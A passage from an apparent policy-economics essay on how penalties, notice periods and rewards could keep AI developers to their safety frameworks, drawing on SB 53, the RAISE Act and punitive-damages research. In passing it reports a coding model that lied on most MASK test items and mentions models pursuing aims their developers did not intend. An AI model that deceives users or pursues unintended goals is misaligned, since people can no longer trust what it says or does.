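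Concern about legal uncertainty is similar to the fear of a mistaken penalty, *qF*. But refusing the code doesn't remove the risk of a fine, because the AI Act's duties also apply to companies that don't sign. Meta has also opposed AI rules more generally. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), it lobbied against SB 1047 and opposed New York's RAISE Act through affiliated groups.

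### Vague promises and mistaken penalties

A hypothetical developer that promises "adequate" monitoring can make a penalty less likely by spending more, so it may spend too much on avoiding one, consistent with Craswell's objection to multipliers.

| Spending on monitoring | Expected harm | Chance of a penalty | Developer's total cost, €40 million penalty | Developer's total cost, €160 million penalty | Developer's total cost, €720 million penalty |
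|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10 million | €30 million | 30% | €22 million | €58 million | €226 million |
| €20 million | €12 million | 10% | €24 million | €36 million | €92 million |
| €40 million | €10 million | 2% | €40.8 million | €43.2 million | €54.4 million |

Spending €20 million is best for society because it minimizes the sum of spending and harm, at €32 million. The developer chooses that amount if the penalty is €160 million and spends too little if the penalty is €40 million. If the penalty is €720 million, the developer spends an extra €20 million to prevent €2 million of harm.

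Developers and their critics already disagree about what frameworks mean. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity ability. Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it meant the safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. Two outside analysts thought the wording was clear. A court could interpret unclear wording against the company that wrote it. That would encourage clearer promises, but it could also punish an honest misreading very heavily.

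Numerical limits help, but developers can still dispute whether they apply. Gallagher reports that xAI's framework ruled out releasing a model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK test. A week after publishing the framework, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9% and said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding.

SB 53 gives some protection against mistaken penalties. A false or misleading statement doesn't break the law if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that honestly believes its model is safe therefore still needs reasonable grounds for saying so. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this exemption among the changes that addressed opposition, and the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) includes it in its summary of the enacted law.

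But the exemption covers only statements. If a clerical error leads a developer to announce that testing has finished, the announcement may be exempt, but releasing the model too soon still breaks the framework. Extending the exemption to honest breaches would make promises less risky, though some dishonest developers would use it to escape penalties. If the extension cut *q* from 5% to 1% and *p* from 25% to 22%, the large developer would wait at any penalty above €857 million, and the promise would be worth making at any penalty below €2 billion.

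### Whether punitive damages made American companies safer

Heavy penalties are worth these side effects only if they change what companies do. Viscusi (1998) tested this in *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* by comparing the four American states that did not allow punitive damages (Michigan, Nebraska, New Hampshire and Washington) with the rest of the country.

Between 1988 and 1992 the four states had 10.1 toxic chemical accidents per 100,000 people, compared with about 13.5 elsewhere, but the difference was not statistically significant. In both groups, 36% of industrial sites reduced their toxic discharges. Allowing for differences in income and industry did not reveal a deterrent effect either.

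Viscusi concluded that punitive damages are so unpredictable that companies can't tell which decisions will lead to them. Companies may respond by withdrawing from a market or keeping risky new products off it, which can deprive society of useful products without making the remaining ones safer. He proposed abolishing punitive damages against corporations in environmental and safety cases.

In *A Flawed Case Against Punitive Damages*, Luban (1998) listed thirteen errors in this argument and objected that it ignored punishment as a purpose in its own right. He suggested that national companies may follow the same safety practices everywhere, in which case the four states would benefit from penalties in the others. In *Why There is No Defense of Punitive Damages*, Viscusi (1998) replied that he had chosen mostly local risks, such as chemical spills, and that differences between states in workers'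 compensation do affect job safety.

Theodore Eisenberg also published a critique, *Measuring the Deterrent Effect of Punitive Damages* (1998). He had found in earlier work that punitive awards are fairly predictable. Viscusi answered that Eisenberg's statistical model explained only 12% of the variation in whether a plaintiff received one. Viscusi admitted that no test can prove that punitive damages have zero deterrent effect.

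Multinational Monitor (1999) criticised Exxon for paying for the study while the company was fighting a $5 billion punitive award over its Alaskan oil spill. Viscusi disclosed the grant on the first page.

The four states together had only 17 million people, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest effect. If punitive damages failed because they were unpredictable, a fixed penalty for a breach that anyone can check should work better. Viscusi himself cites evidence that companies discharge less water pollution where officials enforce the limits more actively.

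### Ways to keep promises strict

A legislature can make the most important promises compulsory so that developers can't avoid penalties by promising less. The penalty then has to exceed *G*/(*p* − *q*), but nobody has to persuade the developer to make the promise. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed required reasonable safeguards and barred releases that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. The amended Act follows California's approach.

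CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Legislators may write poor technical standards or ones that soon become outdated. Gallagher suggests copying American accounting, where an expert private board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board.

Some economists and computer scientists see advantages in voluntary promises. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model a race between two developers in which cutting corners makes a developer faster but may cause a disaster that wipes out that developer's winnings. If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, both do better by cutting corners when the risk of disaster is below 33%, and both choose to be careful when it is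 above 78%. Between those levels, each cuts corners although both would do better if both were careful.

Punishing all corner-cutting discourages useful speed in low-risk races. Han and colleagues find it works better to let developers choose whether to promise to take precautions, and to punish only those that break the promise. Developers have a reason to promise because a careful developer takes precautions only if its rival has promised too.

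A disaster in this model harms only the developer that caused it, so the result doesn't justify relying on voluntary promises to control risks to other people. The result does support promises that apply only when rivals make them too, which would answer Anthropic's complaint about acting alone. A regulator might have to collect these promises, since competition authorities could object if rivals agreed on launch dates among themselves.

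Notice periods would make optional promises harder to abandon. SB 53 lets a developer publish a change up to 30 days after making it. If a weaker promise took effect only after 90 days' notice, the large developer could not escape its last 90 days of testing by editing the framework. The old promise could also continue to cover any model already in testing. A promise that binds for 90 days is much less burdensome than a permanent one, so a notice period might discourage fewer developers from making promises.

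Reserving the heaviest penalties for deliberate breaches, as Cooter's reasoning suggests, would also make promises less risky. Suppose a developer penalised for an honest mistake pays only €40 million in compensation, and courts can prove intent in four out of five cases of deliberate early release. Deterring a deliberate breach still requires a penalty of €900 million, but a developer that keeps its promise now expects to lose only €2 million to mistaken findings, instead of €45 million. The large developer, which values its promise at €200 million, would make the promise and keep it.

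Governments could instead raise *V* by rewarding developers for stricter promises. The EU already does this to a small extent, because the Commission must consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. If courts don't treat honest mistakes more leniently, the large developer needs an extra €25 million to make its promise worthwhile at a €900 million penalty.

A reward of just over €20 million would be enough if the developer received it only after producing the testers' signed report. Breaking the promise would then mean losing the reward, so the penalty needed would fall to €800 million. Paying a company with €20 billion in sales to keep its word would be hard to defend to taxpayers, so preference in public contracts may be a more realistic reward.
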